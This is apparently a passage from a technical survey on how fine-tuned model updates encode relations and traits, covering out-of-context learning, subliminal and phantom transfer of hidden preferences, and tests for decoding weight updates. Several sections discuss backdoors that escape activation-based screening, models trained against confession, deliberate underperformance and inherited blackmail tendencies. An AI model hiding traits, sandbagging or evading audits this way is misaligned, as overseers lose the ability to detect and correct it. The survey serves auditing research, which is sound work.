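### Telling a stored relation from a computed one

A correct answer about an unstated consequence therefore doesn't show where the answer came from. Turning off written reasoning rules out a search like the one for the free-diver, but the network could still compute the answer internally. Researchers can test for this by changing one fact the answer depends on and leaving the rest of the model alone. In the grafting experiment, John Doe's animal mostly changed with his city when the model computed it, and stayed the same when the model had memorised it.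 For the Tokyo example, researchers could edit the base model so that it links Tokyo with French, then add the original update. An answer of "French" would mean the model computes the language from the city, whereas "Japanese" would suggest that the update stores it directly.

The same problem affects methods that describe updates in words. Introspection adapters and LoRAcles run on the base model, which already links Tokyo with Japanese. If one of them reports that John Doe's neighbours speak Japanese, it may have found only Tokyo in the update and inferred the language from that link.

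## Testing for patterns that no single training example states

In the tests on John Doe and on Alice and Bob, at least one training sentence stated each new fact that the answer depended on. A dataset can also imply something that none of its examples states. The sentence "City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney" puts an unnamed city on a circle around Sydney. Distances from a few other cities narrow its location down to a single point, Paris. If a model trained only on such sentences can say that City 50337 is Paris, training must have combined information from many of them.

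### Naming a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that are now several generations old. They gave codenames to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and trained models to predict distances and compass directions from each codenamed city to known cities. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so that a close neighbour couldn't reveal the answer. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that they wouldn't match figures memorised in pretraining.

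Ten fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models named the right city 56% of the time on average, with no training examples in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning. They could also use the answer to identify which food people eat in the city, giving the right food an average probability of 57% when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

The other four tasks hide different kinds of pattern. The results are for GPT-3.5.

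| Task | What one training example contains | Unstated pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | A distance or direction to a known city | Which city the codename stands for | Right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Flips of a coin with a codename | The coin's bias | Low accuracy, but the models' probabilities separated biases of 0.7 and 0.8 in 22 of 24 models |
| Functions | An input and output of a function with a random name | The function's definition | Correct code for most simple functions, but trouble with ones that multiply and then add |
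| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions produced the data | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden bits is odd or even | The value of each bit | 80% probability on the right value |

A pattern can be spread across many training examples. For the coin task, Treutlein and colleagues calculate that distinguishing the two biases with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips.

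A model might give the right definition by luck, because "x + 14" is a natural answer to a request for a simple function. To account for this, the researchers also asked about the other functions' names and counted how often the model gave the same definition. A model that always picked one of the 19 trained definitions, whatever the name, would score 1 in 19.

On all five tasks, putting up to 200 examples in the prompt worked worse than training on them, and GPT-3.5 essentially failed on three. Treutlein and colleagues infer that models probably work out the pattern during training, rather than by recalling memorised examples when questioned. This evidence is indirect, because a prompt held far fewer examples than the training set, which had up to 32,000 relevant to a single question. They also could not examine the updates, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't release weights. Wang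 and colleagues trained constant vectors on versions of the location and function tasks, and these are better evidence about what an update has to supply.

Models could also run a function backwards, although training always showed the input before the output. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse, which would lead one to expect failure, doesn't apply here because the functions are simple and the base model already knows how to invert them. If training teaches the model that a codename means "x + 14", the model can find the input that gives 20 by subtracting 14, which it learned to do in pretraining.

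*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups these results with the finding that models can describe a behaviour they learned only from examples of it. It also discusses models that learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones. A source's reliability is a pattern across documents, because it depends on whether other training examples are consistent with its claims.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues tested on both models. They still called the ability unreliable and doubted that 2024 models would show it on the more complex patterns that matter for safety. Their results also don't explain why some patterns are easier to learn than others.

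### Relabelling relations the model already knows

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, looked for the explanation in the base model. They took relations that pretrained models already know, such as the one from a place to its continent, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then fine-tuned the model on the new labels for some places, without mentioning continents or the relabelling rule. For example, one training sentence, set in an invented novel, states that the emblem of Italy shows the crab.

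The test is whether a model that has learned "crab" for Paris also answers "crab" for Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning data. The model can't infer this answer from anything about crabs or emblems. It has to infer it from something that the places labelled "crab" have in common with each other and with Munich.

Mehri and Schütze built 70 such relations and tested them on 11 open models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. Some relations link companies to the cities where they have their headquarters, and others link towns to bands of latitude or population. For each relation and model, they measured three things:

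- **Generalisation** is the fine-tuned model's accuracy on subjects left out of the fine-tuning data, using a sentence it had not seen in training.
- **Recall** is the base model's accuracy on the original relation, such as completing "Paris is located in".
- **Pre-linearity** is how well a simple linear classifier can read the original answer from the base model's activation at the subject's name.

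The classifier receives a compressed activation. If h is the activation at "Paris" and μ is the average activation over the subjects, the researchers compute 16 numbers,

z_k = v_k·(h − μ)/σ_k,

where v₁ to v₁₆ are the directions along which the subjects vary most and σ_k is the amount of variation along v_k. The classifier then predicts the continent from z. They scored it only on subjects it had not trained on, subtracted the score for always giving the commonest answer, and kept the test subjects of the fine-tuning experiment out of the process altogether.

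In every model, the relations with high pre-linearity were mostly the ones that generalised. The correlation between pre-linearity and generalisation ranged from 0.87 to 0.92. At a correlation of 0.9, a straight-line prediction from pre-linearity would account for about 81% of the variation in generalisation between relations.

Other properties of a relation could have produced this result. For example, a model might know continents better than population bands, or a relation with few possible answers might be easier to learn. The researchers therefore computed partial correlations, which measure how strongly the two quantities are related after controlling for a third.

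| Allowing for | Correlation, lowest to highest of 11 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.87–0.92 |
| Recall | 0.79–0.86 |
| Number of possible answers | 0.77–0.88 |
| Number of subjects in the fine-tuning data | 0.82–0.89 |
| How often the subjects appear in pretraining text | 0.85–0.91 |
| All four | 0.70–0.82 |

Recall predicted generalisation less well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74, which fell to 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for pre-linearity. So a model can recall a fact that doesn't support further learning. Mehri and Schütze call such facts inert, and those that do support further learning active.

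The choice of labels made little difference. In one model, replacing the animals with words from 13 other categories gave correlations between 0.91 and 0.93. Reassigning the labels and repeating the fine-tuning gave correlations of 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92.

### Wrong answers that follow the base model

The models' mistakes are also informative. Suppose the fine-tuned model answers "zebra" for Munich. This is wrong, but "zebra" was the label for Asia, so the answer can be translated as "Munich is in Asia". If the model failed to learn a pattern, these translations should look random. If it uses the same information as the classifier, they should match the classifier's predictions.

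Mehri and Schütze gave each explanation credit for the errors it matched, splitting the credit when several matched the same error. The classifier's three top-ranked answers received credit for 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% after the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among the subjects. The base model's three top-ranked answers received 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. The errors therefore match the classifier's answers more closely than the base model's direct answers. Most of the credit went to other explanations or to none, so the classifier is far from a complete account of individual errors.

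### Why one label spreads to other subjects

A simplified update shows how fine-tuning could reuse a relation. Suppose that one matrix receives e + p₁ for Paris, e + p₂ for Rome and e + m for Munich. The direction e is common to all European places, the others belong to single cities, and all of them have length 1 and are at right angles. Let c be the output direction that promotes "crab". As in Zhong and Raghunathan's argument about repeated examples, each training example adds c times its own input to the update. After equal training on n European cities, the update is

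ΔW = c(ne + p₁ + … + pₙ)ᵀ.

With n training cities, the weight update adds (n + 1)c for Paris. The shared direction contributes n, and Paris's own direction contributes 1. For Munich, which was not in the training data, the update adds nc. With ten training cities, Munich gets a push of 10 towards "crab" and Paris gets a push of 11.

If the base model has no direction e at this point in the network, and can find a city's continent only through a later lookup, the update becomes c(p₁ + … + pₙ)ᵀ. It still adds c for Paris and every other training city, but it adds nothing for Munich. Both updates fit the training data perfectly, but only the one that uses e generalises.

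The experiment fits this account. Every model reached 100% accuracy on the subjects in its fine-tuning data for every relation, including those that generalised badly, so the differences in generalisation lie in what else the update affected. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights, so the finding is not limited to adapters.

But this is a correlation across relations. Mehri and Schütze did not change how linearly a model represents a relation and measure the effect, and they did not examine the weight updates. High pre-linearity could also mean that subjects with the same answer resemble each other in many ways. European cities, for example, have more in common than their continent, so an update might spread "crab" among them because of that general resemblance, without using anything equivalent to "is located in". In either case, the common structure existed before fine-tuning.

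### Relations that appear while memorising a graph

A model trained from scratch has no previously learned relations to reuse. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained such models, mainly transformers, to memorise graphs. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, and the links between pairs of them, called edges. Each memorisation example has one node as the input and a neighbour as the target, so it contains only one edge.

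They compare two ways to store the edges. In associative memory, each node u has an arbitrary vector Φ(u), and a separate matrix works as a lookup table. The score for a link between u and v is

Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v),

which is high only if the two appeared together in training. In geometric memory, the vectors do the work themselves, and the score is Φ(u)ᵀΦ(v).

The difference appears with nodes that never occur together. For example, the nodes in a chain A–B–C–D could have vectors of length 1 at angles of 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°. Neighbours then score cos 30° ≈ 0.87, nodes two steps apart score 0.5, and A and D, three steps apart, score 0. These scores correctly put C closer to A than D is, though neither pair appeared in a training example. A lookup table would score both pairs 0.

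To see whether models can use such distances, Noroozizadeh and colleagues built graphs with many separate paths of equal length leading out from one root. The models memorised all the edges and trained on writing the full path from the root to some of the end points. The test used other end points, whose full paths had not appeared in training.

The first step from the root is difficult because the model must pick the right branch before it has written anything else. With a lookup table, it would have to trace the path back internally, one lookup per step, and training gives no feedback on the intermediate lookups. The time needed to learn this should grow exponentially with the length of the path. If the nodes on a path have similar vectors, the model only has to find the branch whose vector is closest to that of the end point. The models succeeded even on very large graphs, whereas models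 that receive a new graph in each prompt fail on small ones.

On the large graphs, these models needed training on each edge in both directions to avoid the reversal curse. Models in the path test had also practised finding paths, so that result alone doesn't show that memorising edges is enough. However, the geometry also appeared without path practice.

They call its cause unclear because the usual explanations don't account for it:

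- Training doesn't require it, since a lookup table fits the edges equally well.
- Lack of space doesn't force it, since it appears in models with enough room for a lookup table.
- It isn't always simpler. A lookup table needs about one entry per edge, while the geometry needs a whole vector per node, and the models learned the geometry even where it was the more complex of the two.
- It isn't easier for training to find.

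Noroozizadeh and colleagues partially explain this for a much smaller model, which consists only of node vectors. A graph can be written as a matrix A with a 1 for each pair of neighbours, and the entries of A^ℓ count the routes with ℓ steps. If A splits into parts with strengths λ₁, λ₂ and so on, A^ℓ has the same parts with strengths λ₁^ℓ, λ₂^ℓ and so on. A part twice as strong as another in A is therefore 32 times as strong in A⁵, so the strongest parts carry most of the information about distant nodes. The researchers found that ordinary training of the small model favours these parts by itself. It is not yet known why transformers also learn a geometry, though a weaker one.

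This is good evidence that weights can come to contain relations that no training example states. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because the tasks are symbolic and involve a single kind of link, and because training shaped every node's vector from the beginning. An adapter that leaves the token vectors frozen has less freedom to rearrange how entities are represented. Balesni and colleagues' fine-tuned models performed at chance when they had to combine two new facts without writing out the steps. They should have done better if training had placed each person's vector close to that of the spouse's birthplace.

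Geometric memory would also be hard to decode. No part of the weights corresponds to the pair A and C alone, because their score depends on where training placed both nodes relative to all the others. Changing one fact could therefore disturb many others, and the model could report false links between nodes that happen to lie close together.

### Traits in data that do not display them

The pattern can also be a preference or habit of the model that wrote the training data. In subliminal learning, which gave the cat model its preference, a student model picks up a teacher's favourite animal from number sequences the teacher wrote. Anthropic reports on its research blog that the effect also occurs when the training data is code or written reasoning, and when the trait is misalignment.

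No sequence mentions the animal, but the teacher's numbers might still carry some trace of it. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on uniformly random numbers instead of a teacher's. They calculated how much training on each number would push the model towards a chosen animal, such as the elephant. They then repeated the training, using that calculation to choose which numbers to leave out of the loss. This changed which animal the model named as its favourite.

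Random numbers contain no information about elephants. The only information in this training set comes from which numbers the researchers left out, and they chose those based on how the model itself responded to training. The link between "713" and elephants must therefore come from the model. It also seems accidental, since the most effective numbers differed between models, even those trained the same way with different random seeds. Long and Paulo describe the work as preliminary and don't know why the method works.

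Accidental links would explain why subliminal learning usually fails when the teacher and student come from different base models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a kind of transfer without this limit. A teacher with a hidden preference for a person, country or religion wrote short answers to ordinary requests, and the researchers removed the answers that referred to it. Students from other model families still acquired the preference. When a Gemma 3 teacher favoured Ronald Reagan, the rate at which students named him as a favourite rose from zero to 96% in Qwen3-14B and 74% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 6% in Gemma 4 12B. With Catholicism as the target, Gemma 4 reached 38% and Qwen3 only 12%, so the strength of the transfer is hard to predict.

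Inspecting examples one at a time barely helps identify the affected ones. None of the main filters flagged more than 6% of the affected examples, about the same rate as for clean ones, even when the filter was a language model given a full description of the method and the target. A classifier trained to sort examples into clean data and four different targets was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the examples do contain a weak signal. Training on thousands of answers with the same slight bias can change a model.

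Testing the finished model worked better, at least for the simplest cases. Asking models directly about their preferences raised suspicion in 100% of evaluations of affected models, compared with 30% for the control. This was much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used the clean and affected datasets from *Phantom Transfer* to test ways of tracing a trait back to the training data. They report that GradDiff, a method that needs no examples labelled with the trait, can identify what the teacher favoured. So even when filters can't find the trait in individual answers, the dataset as a whole can reveal it. The test is easier than most real cases because it includes a matching clean dataset, which someone with a suspicious dataset will rarely have.

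### Inherited habits in ordinary training

Traits also pass between models when nobody tries to hide them. Developers often use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Conmy showed in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* that distillation can pass on negative emotion, political censorship and a tendency to use blackmail, and the traits can survive the removal of examples that obviously show them. This inheritance could cause some unplanned safety shifts like those Yoshida and colleagues measured.

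*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers) lists several possible reasons. The filter may miss very mild instances of the trait, which then grow into stronger ones. The trait may transfer subliminally, through links unrelated to meaning. Or the answers may be evidence of what sort of character wrote them, and the student model takes on that character, including parts that the answers don't show.

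*Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026) shows how hard it is to tell whether a student model has picked up a hidden signal or strengthened a mild pattern visible in its training examples. The paper studies motivated reasoning, or arguing towards a preferred conclusion, using a teacher model that favours gambles and sometimes makes excuses for choosing them when a rule forbids it. Students could learn to make such excuses even from dilemmas in which the rules allowed either option, so no training answer broke a rule. However, the students trained on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers, and they may have strengthened a mild bias that was visible in that reasoning.

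### Does the update contain the relation or point to it?

In the animal-label experiment, the researchers chose the link from Europe to "crab" at random, so the update must contain it. The base model already linked Munich to Europe. When the label spread to new places, the update appears to hold a few new links attached to categories the base model already had, but when it didn't spread, the update behaves more like a list of separate facts about the training subjects. The same training procedure produced both kinds of update, depending on how the base model represented the original relation.

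The location and function tasks also combine new information from the update with knowledge from pretraining. The update must link "City 50337" to Paris, but the model's knowledge of French food and world geography comes from pretraining. The base model probably had no ready-made representation of a function such as x + 883, which GPT-3.5 also learned to define. The update could still build one from addition and a number, both of which the base model knows. The hidden bits in the parity task are the purest case of new information, since each bit's value is arbitrary.

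For inherited traits, most of the evidence suggests that the weight update points to concepts the model already has. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses existing neuron functions, including in models that learned traits subliminally. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different model families learn similar associations between wording and subjects in pretraining, which would let the same text push all of them towards Reagan, but they have not identified the wording responsible.

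Draganov and colleagues report one result that they call confusing and that is difficult to fit into this picture. They steered a teacher with a constant vector for the chosen preference and trained students on its answers. The answers expressed the preference openly, yet they usually passed it on less well than the filtered answers of a teacher that had received instructions. This doesn't contradict the finding that students trained on number sequences learn a single direction, because a vector that makes a teacher express a preference may not leave the same traces in its writing as an instruction does. But it means that students can't be learning only from the preference visible in the text.

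Geometric memory is the clearest evidence for the opposite reading, because training there creates relations that no earlier model supplied. It is not known whether fine-tuning a pretrained model can do the same for new entities. For the animal labels, the editing test from the Tokyo example would distinguish the two readings. If the base model were edited to place Munich in Asia, an update that only points to the continents should make the model answer "zebra" instead of "crab".

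## Checking that a decoded concept is real

A decoding method can give a convincing label to an update that encodes something else. An examiner can test a label in four steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Find the floor and the ceiling, meaning how well someone could do without reading the update and how well a perfect reader could do.
2. Give the reader another model's update and see whether its answer changes.
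3. Write down how adding or removing the decoded direction should change the model's behaviour, then try it.
4. Repeat the tests on inputs unlike the training data.

### Floors and ceilings

Goel and colleagues set the floor by questioning their hidden-topic models without the secret code, and the ceiling by questioning them with it. Asking one question with the code gave only an intermediate score, because the models often fail to show the trained behaviour even when the code is present. Relying on that score would have set the ceiling too low and made the introspection adapter appear to exceed it.

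The wording of a question can also give away the answer. For the basketball model, "Which sport does this model like?" already reveals that the model likes a sport. Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, avoid this by drawing from 224 general questions that don't depend on what the update teaches. Their reader is a copy of Qwen3-14B, which they trained to describe an update added to its weights.

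A reader can also score well by repeating a similar example from its training data. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover skill documents (short instructions for handling a kind of task) from adapters made to replace them. They scored each method by the share of the original document's key instructions that it recovered. Returning the training document that best matched the adapter recovered 26.9%, more than any method that wrote a new document from the weights alone. But seven of the 37 test skills had near-copies in the training data, and on the other 30 this method recovered 15.3%.

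Measuring how much an adapter has learned sets a ceiling for decoding and helps to explain a low score. Most of Swadha and colleagues' best results come from adapters that had stored the document's text. Their trained readers recovered 1–2% of the instructions from adapters that had learned only to behave as the document instructs. Yet attaching those adapters to the base model restored 47–58% of the improvement that the original document produced on test tasks, so the adapters contained much of the skill even though the readers did not recover it.

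### Swapping in another update

Swadha and colleagues also ran their readers with an adapter for a different skill. The soft-prompt writer turns the adapter's numbers into input vectors for a language model. The instruction writer gets keywords and similar instructions that the researchers looked up using the weights. The Executing Writer gets the same text and, like an introspection adapter, also runs the adapted model with a second, trained adapter on top.

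| Reader | Instructions recovered, right adapter | Instructions recovered, another skill's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-prompt writer | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Instruction writer | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Executing Writer | 43.7% | 1.3% |

With the right adapter, the soft-prompt writer and the instruction writer look equally good. Swapping in a different adapter shows that the soft-prompt writer hardly uses the adapter and mostly writes what skill documents tend to contain.

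The swapped update should be of the same kind as the correct one, or the test is too easy. Chen and colleagues swapped updates that teach a fact with other fact updates, and updates that teach a behaviour with other behaviour updates. The correct update made each token of the correct description about 25% more probable on average than no update did (a loss difference of 0.2227), but only about 13% more probable than a swapped update did (0.1255). About 44% of the apparent benefit, measured in loss, therefore came from having any real update, whatever it taught.

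A reader can pass this test and still have little practical use. When Chen and colleagues used the Imprint Reader to generate its own descriptions, at least one of 100 attempts per update was complete and correct for only 2% of new fact updates and 16% of new behaviour updates.

Swapping is just as useful for token lists. Swadha and colleagues trained three adapters to play ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. One learned an arbitrary habit of typing "inventory" just before the winning move, another learned to type "look" after first picking something up, and the third learned neither. When the researchers scored the updates' singular directions against the vocabulary, the habit words ranked at the top, but they did so even for the adapter with neither habit. Activation differences worked better once the researchers subtracted the average over all three adapters. "Inventory" then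 ranked first for the adapter with that habit and 447th and 5,113th for the other two, though the researchers chose the layer after seeing the results.

### Does reading an update guarantee inside information?

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) question a family of methods that put one model's activations into a second model, the verbaliser, which describes them in words. The description is valuable if it conveys privileged information, meaning information that nobody could get from the input text or by prompting the model.

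In a baseline test, Llama 3.1 8B received the original text and the question, without any activations. It answered 64% of factual questions correctly on average, the same as a verbaliser trained to read activations, while Patchscope answered 38% correctly. The text could also be reconstructed from the activations, and answers based on the reconstruction alone were often about as accurate. A correct description may therefore show only that the activations preserve the input.

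Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a target model on facts about invented people. When the attributes fitted the background that each name suggested, the trained verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for a model that had only the text. The verbaliser's score fell to 3% after the researchers shuffled the attributes. With made-up names and made-up attributes, it fell to 0%, although the target model had learned the facts.

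The reverse test paired a verbaliser that had learned the made-up facts with a target model that had not. The verbaliser gave the made-up answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers were luck, but the target model contained none of these facts for a faithful verbaliser to decode.

Goel and colleagues reply that their own task avoids this problem because any information about a weight update is privileged by construction, since the base model can't already contain what a later fine-tune added. The information is privileged, but a reader can give a correct answer without using it. If 30% of the adapters in a test set are for role-play, a reader that always answers "role-play" will be right 30% of the time.

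In the hidden-topic test, every update had a different topic, so a reader that always named the same one could match only one in 100. Public fine-tunes probably serve a few common purposes much more often than others, so guessing could succeed more often on them. The test doesn't rule out correct guesses about those purposes.

Swadha and colleagues measured how much guessing can achieve. An agent that could run the base and adapted models on practice tasks wrote a skill document. The researchers gave the document to the base model and recorded its success on new tasks. In the control, the agent worked with an adapter for a different task.

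| What the adapter had learned | Right adapter | Wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary conventions for a configuration file | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| An arbitrary rule for sorting support tickets | 87.3% | 64.5% |
| An arithmetic rule for fees | 46.7% | 39.4% |
| Expert play in ALFWorld | 58.1% | 52.1% |

Only the first two differences are clearly larger than chance. Any competent player would do most of what the ALFWorld adapter does, so the agent could work out good instructions without it. When the agent could revise its document over several rounds of feedback on task success, it did about as well with no adapter (67.3%) as with the right one (65.3%). The "by construction" reply is therefore safest for arbitrary content, such as an invented name or a strange habit. For a common topic or a sensible behaviour, the examiner needs the swap test.

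### Predicting what an intervention will do

A researcher who sees the result of an intervention before deciding what would confirm the label can usually find some change that fits it. To guard against this, Swadha and colleagues wrote down their pass criteria before each agent experiment, and they report missing two of them. One criterion required a document alone to recover at least 80% of the adapter's gain in ALFWorld, but the best group averaged 75%. The other required the right adapter to give the agent with feedback a 5-point lead, but the agent finished 2 points behind.

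Chen and colleagues used the Imprint Reader to choose which weights to change in the original Qwen3-14B. They wrote a target description, such as having learned to refuse dangerous requests, and computed how each of the reader's weights affects the probability of that description. Because the two models have the same layout, they could use the result to pick 0.5% of the original model's weight rows to set to zero. Before any change, the original model refused 57.9% of harmful requests. Zeroing the rows chosen for the description about refusing raised this to 64.1%, and zeroing the rows chosen for one about relaxing refusals lowered it to 55.4%. The same calculation on the untrained model didn't separate the two targets, so the signal came from training the reader. This tests whether the reader links words to the right weights in general, which is weaker than confirming a label for one particular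 fine-tune.

In a second experiment, the target description was about solving mathematics problems by setting intermediate goals, revisiting earlier steps and checking results. After the edit, backtracking phrases rose from 0.327 to 0.687 per 1,000 tokens and sub-goal phrases from 5.390 to 6.015. Verification phrases barely changed, from 0.563 to 0.577, which someone looking only for changes that fit the description could easily miss. Just putting the description in the prompt raised them to 0.704.

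An intervention can fail even when the label is right. The agents that studied Swadha and colleagues' "inventory" and "look" adapters named the right habit in 10 of 12 sessions and never named the wrong one. But when the base model received the agents' documents, it won while following the habit in only 0.5% of games for "inventory" and 5.3% for "look". Even when explicitly instructed to follow the habit, it did so in only 3% and 19% of games, respectively. The examiner should therefore first confirm that the intervention can produce the behaviour.

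Editing the weight update doesn't depend on how well a model follows instructions. Keeping only the MLP part of the "inventory" adapter gave 92% rule success, compared with 7% for the attention part alone. The rank-1 cut in *svd on weight differences for model auditing* is a similar edit that can keep the implanted behaviour but remove the training against confession, so the examiner can then question the edited model.

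### Trying contexts unlike the training data

A label that works on prompts like the training data may fail on other prompts, and tests on narrowly trained models can miss this because overfitting spreads the models' topic to unrelated text. Average scores can miss it too. Swadha and colleagues' agent, given feedback, wrote documents that recovered 71% of the ALFWorld adapter's gain, which suggests that they describe the adapter fairly well. But the adapter won every game that involved picking up, cleaning, heating or cooling one object, and none of the 17 games that required two objects. The base model won 24% of the two-object games without the documents and 35% with them. The documents therefore predict an improvement on games where the adapter made the model worse.

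Testing in fresh contexts can't rule out a hidden trigger, because the examiner may never include it. Zhong and Raghunathan similarly point out that methods that read activations often need text similar to the training data, while a backdoor by definition responds to something unusual. This is a good reason to read the weights directly, although that method has its own problem.

### Interference weights

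Some large connections between the interpretable parts of a model are irrelevant to its behaviour or make it worse. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studied these interference weights in small artificial models, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) found them in a transformer trained on real text.

A token can have a sizeable connection to an unrelated output because the model has more things to represent than it has dimensions. The transformer's residual stream has to carry 4,096 different tokens in 256 dimensions, and at most 256 directions can be at right angles to one another. If the directions were random, the best accidental match among 4,096 would typically have a cosine of about 0.23.

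Turner and colleagues rewrote a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, MLP features and output scores. In one example, the model is given "ACETYLCHOLIN" and correctly predicts "E". The last input token is "IN", whose largest direct connection is to "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this connection affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

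The researchers measured two properties of each connection. Its helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises when they remove it, so a harmful connection has a negative value. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the predictions, for better or worse. For a connection of size w that leads to an output token, effectiveness is

½w² × the average of s²p(1 − p),

where s is how active the source is and p is the probability the model gives to the token. Suppose s is always 1. A connection of size 4 to a token with probability 0.00001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00008. A connection of size 1 to a token with probability 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, a thousand times more, despite being a quarter of the size. The real "utions" connection was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN".

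Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful. But helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size, so size alone can't separate them. For example, a feature that responds to Chinese text had its largest connections to pieces of Chinese characters, and these were helpful.

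This is a problem for any method that reads weights without the contexts in which they act. The values of s and p exist only when the model processes text, and the researchers averaged them over about 537 million tokens. Projecting an update's output directions onto the vocabulary gives the size of a connection but neither of these values. Interference might explain why "clarinet" appeared among the top tokens of a vector for cautious behaviour, though nobody has tested this. Turner and colleagues studied the complete weights of a tiny model, so it is also unknown how much interference fine-tuning updates contain.

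Measuring effectiveness on ordinary text can miss a backdoor. If the source of a connection responds only to the backdoor's trigger, s is zero on every text without the trigger, and so is the connection's effectiveness. On such text, an examiner can't distinguish a dormant backdoor from interference, so discarding ineffective connections could discard the backdoor too.

### How many alarms are false

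When bad fine-tunes are rare, most of the flags from even an accurate reader are false alarms. Suppose an examiner screens 10,000 adapters, 2% of which are bad, with a reader that flags 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. The reader would flag 180 bad adapters and 980 good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Good | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
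| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,160 flagged adapters, 180 (about 16%) are bad. Catching every bad adapter would raise that share to only 17%, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 65%.

A real introspection adapter can give much weaker evidence. With Shenoy and colleagues' adapter, models that deliberately underperform claimed to do so only about twice as often as models that don't. If 2% of models deliberately underperformed and the same ratio held, one such claim would raise the probability that a model was doing so to only about 4%.

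False-alarm rates also depend on which harmless updates the examiner tests. Chen and colleagues trained the Imprint Reader to report nothing for empty updates and random noise, and it learned this quickly. A harmless fine-tune is a harder test, because its update encodes something real that the Imprint Reader could misreport as harmful.

A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first check's. If it also has the same error rates, it would leave 162 bad adapters and 98 good ones on the list, so 62% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Two readers trained on the same set of behaviours would probably wrongly report the same behaviours, so an intervention is likely to remove more false alarms than a second reader would.
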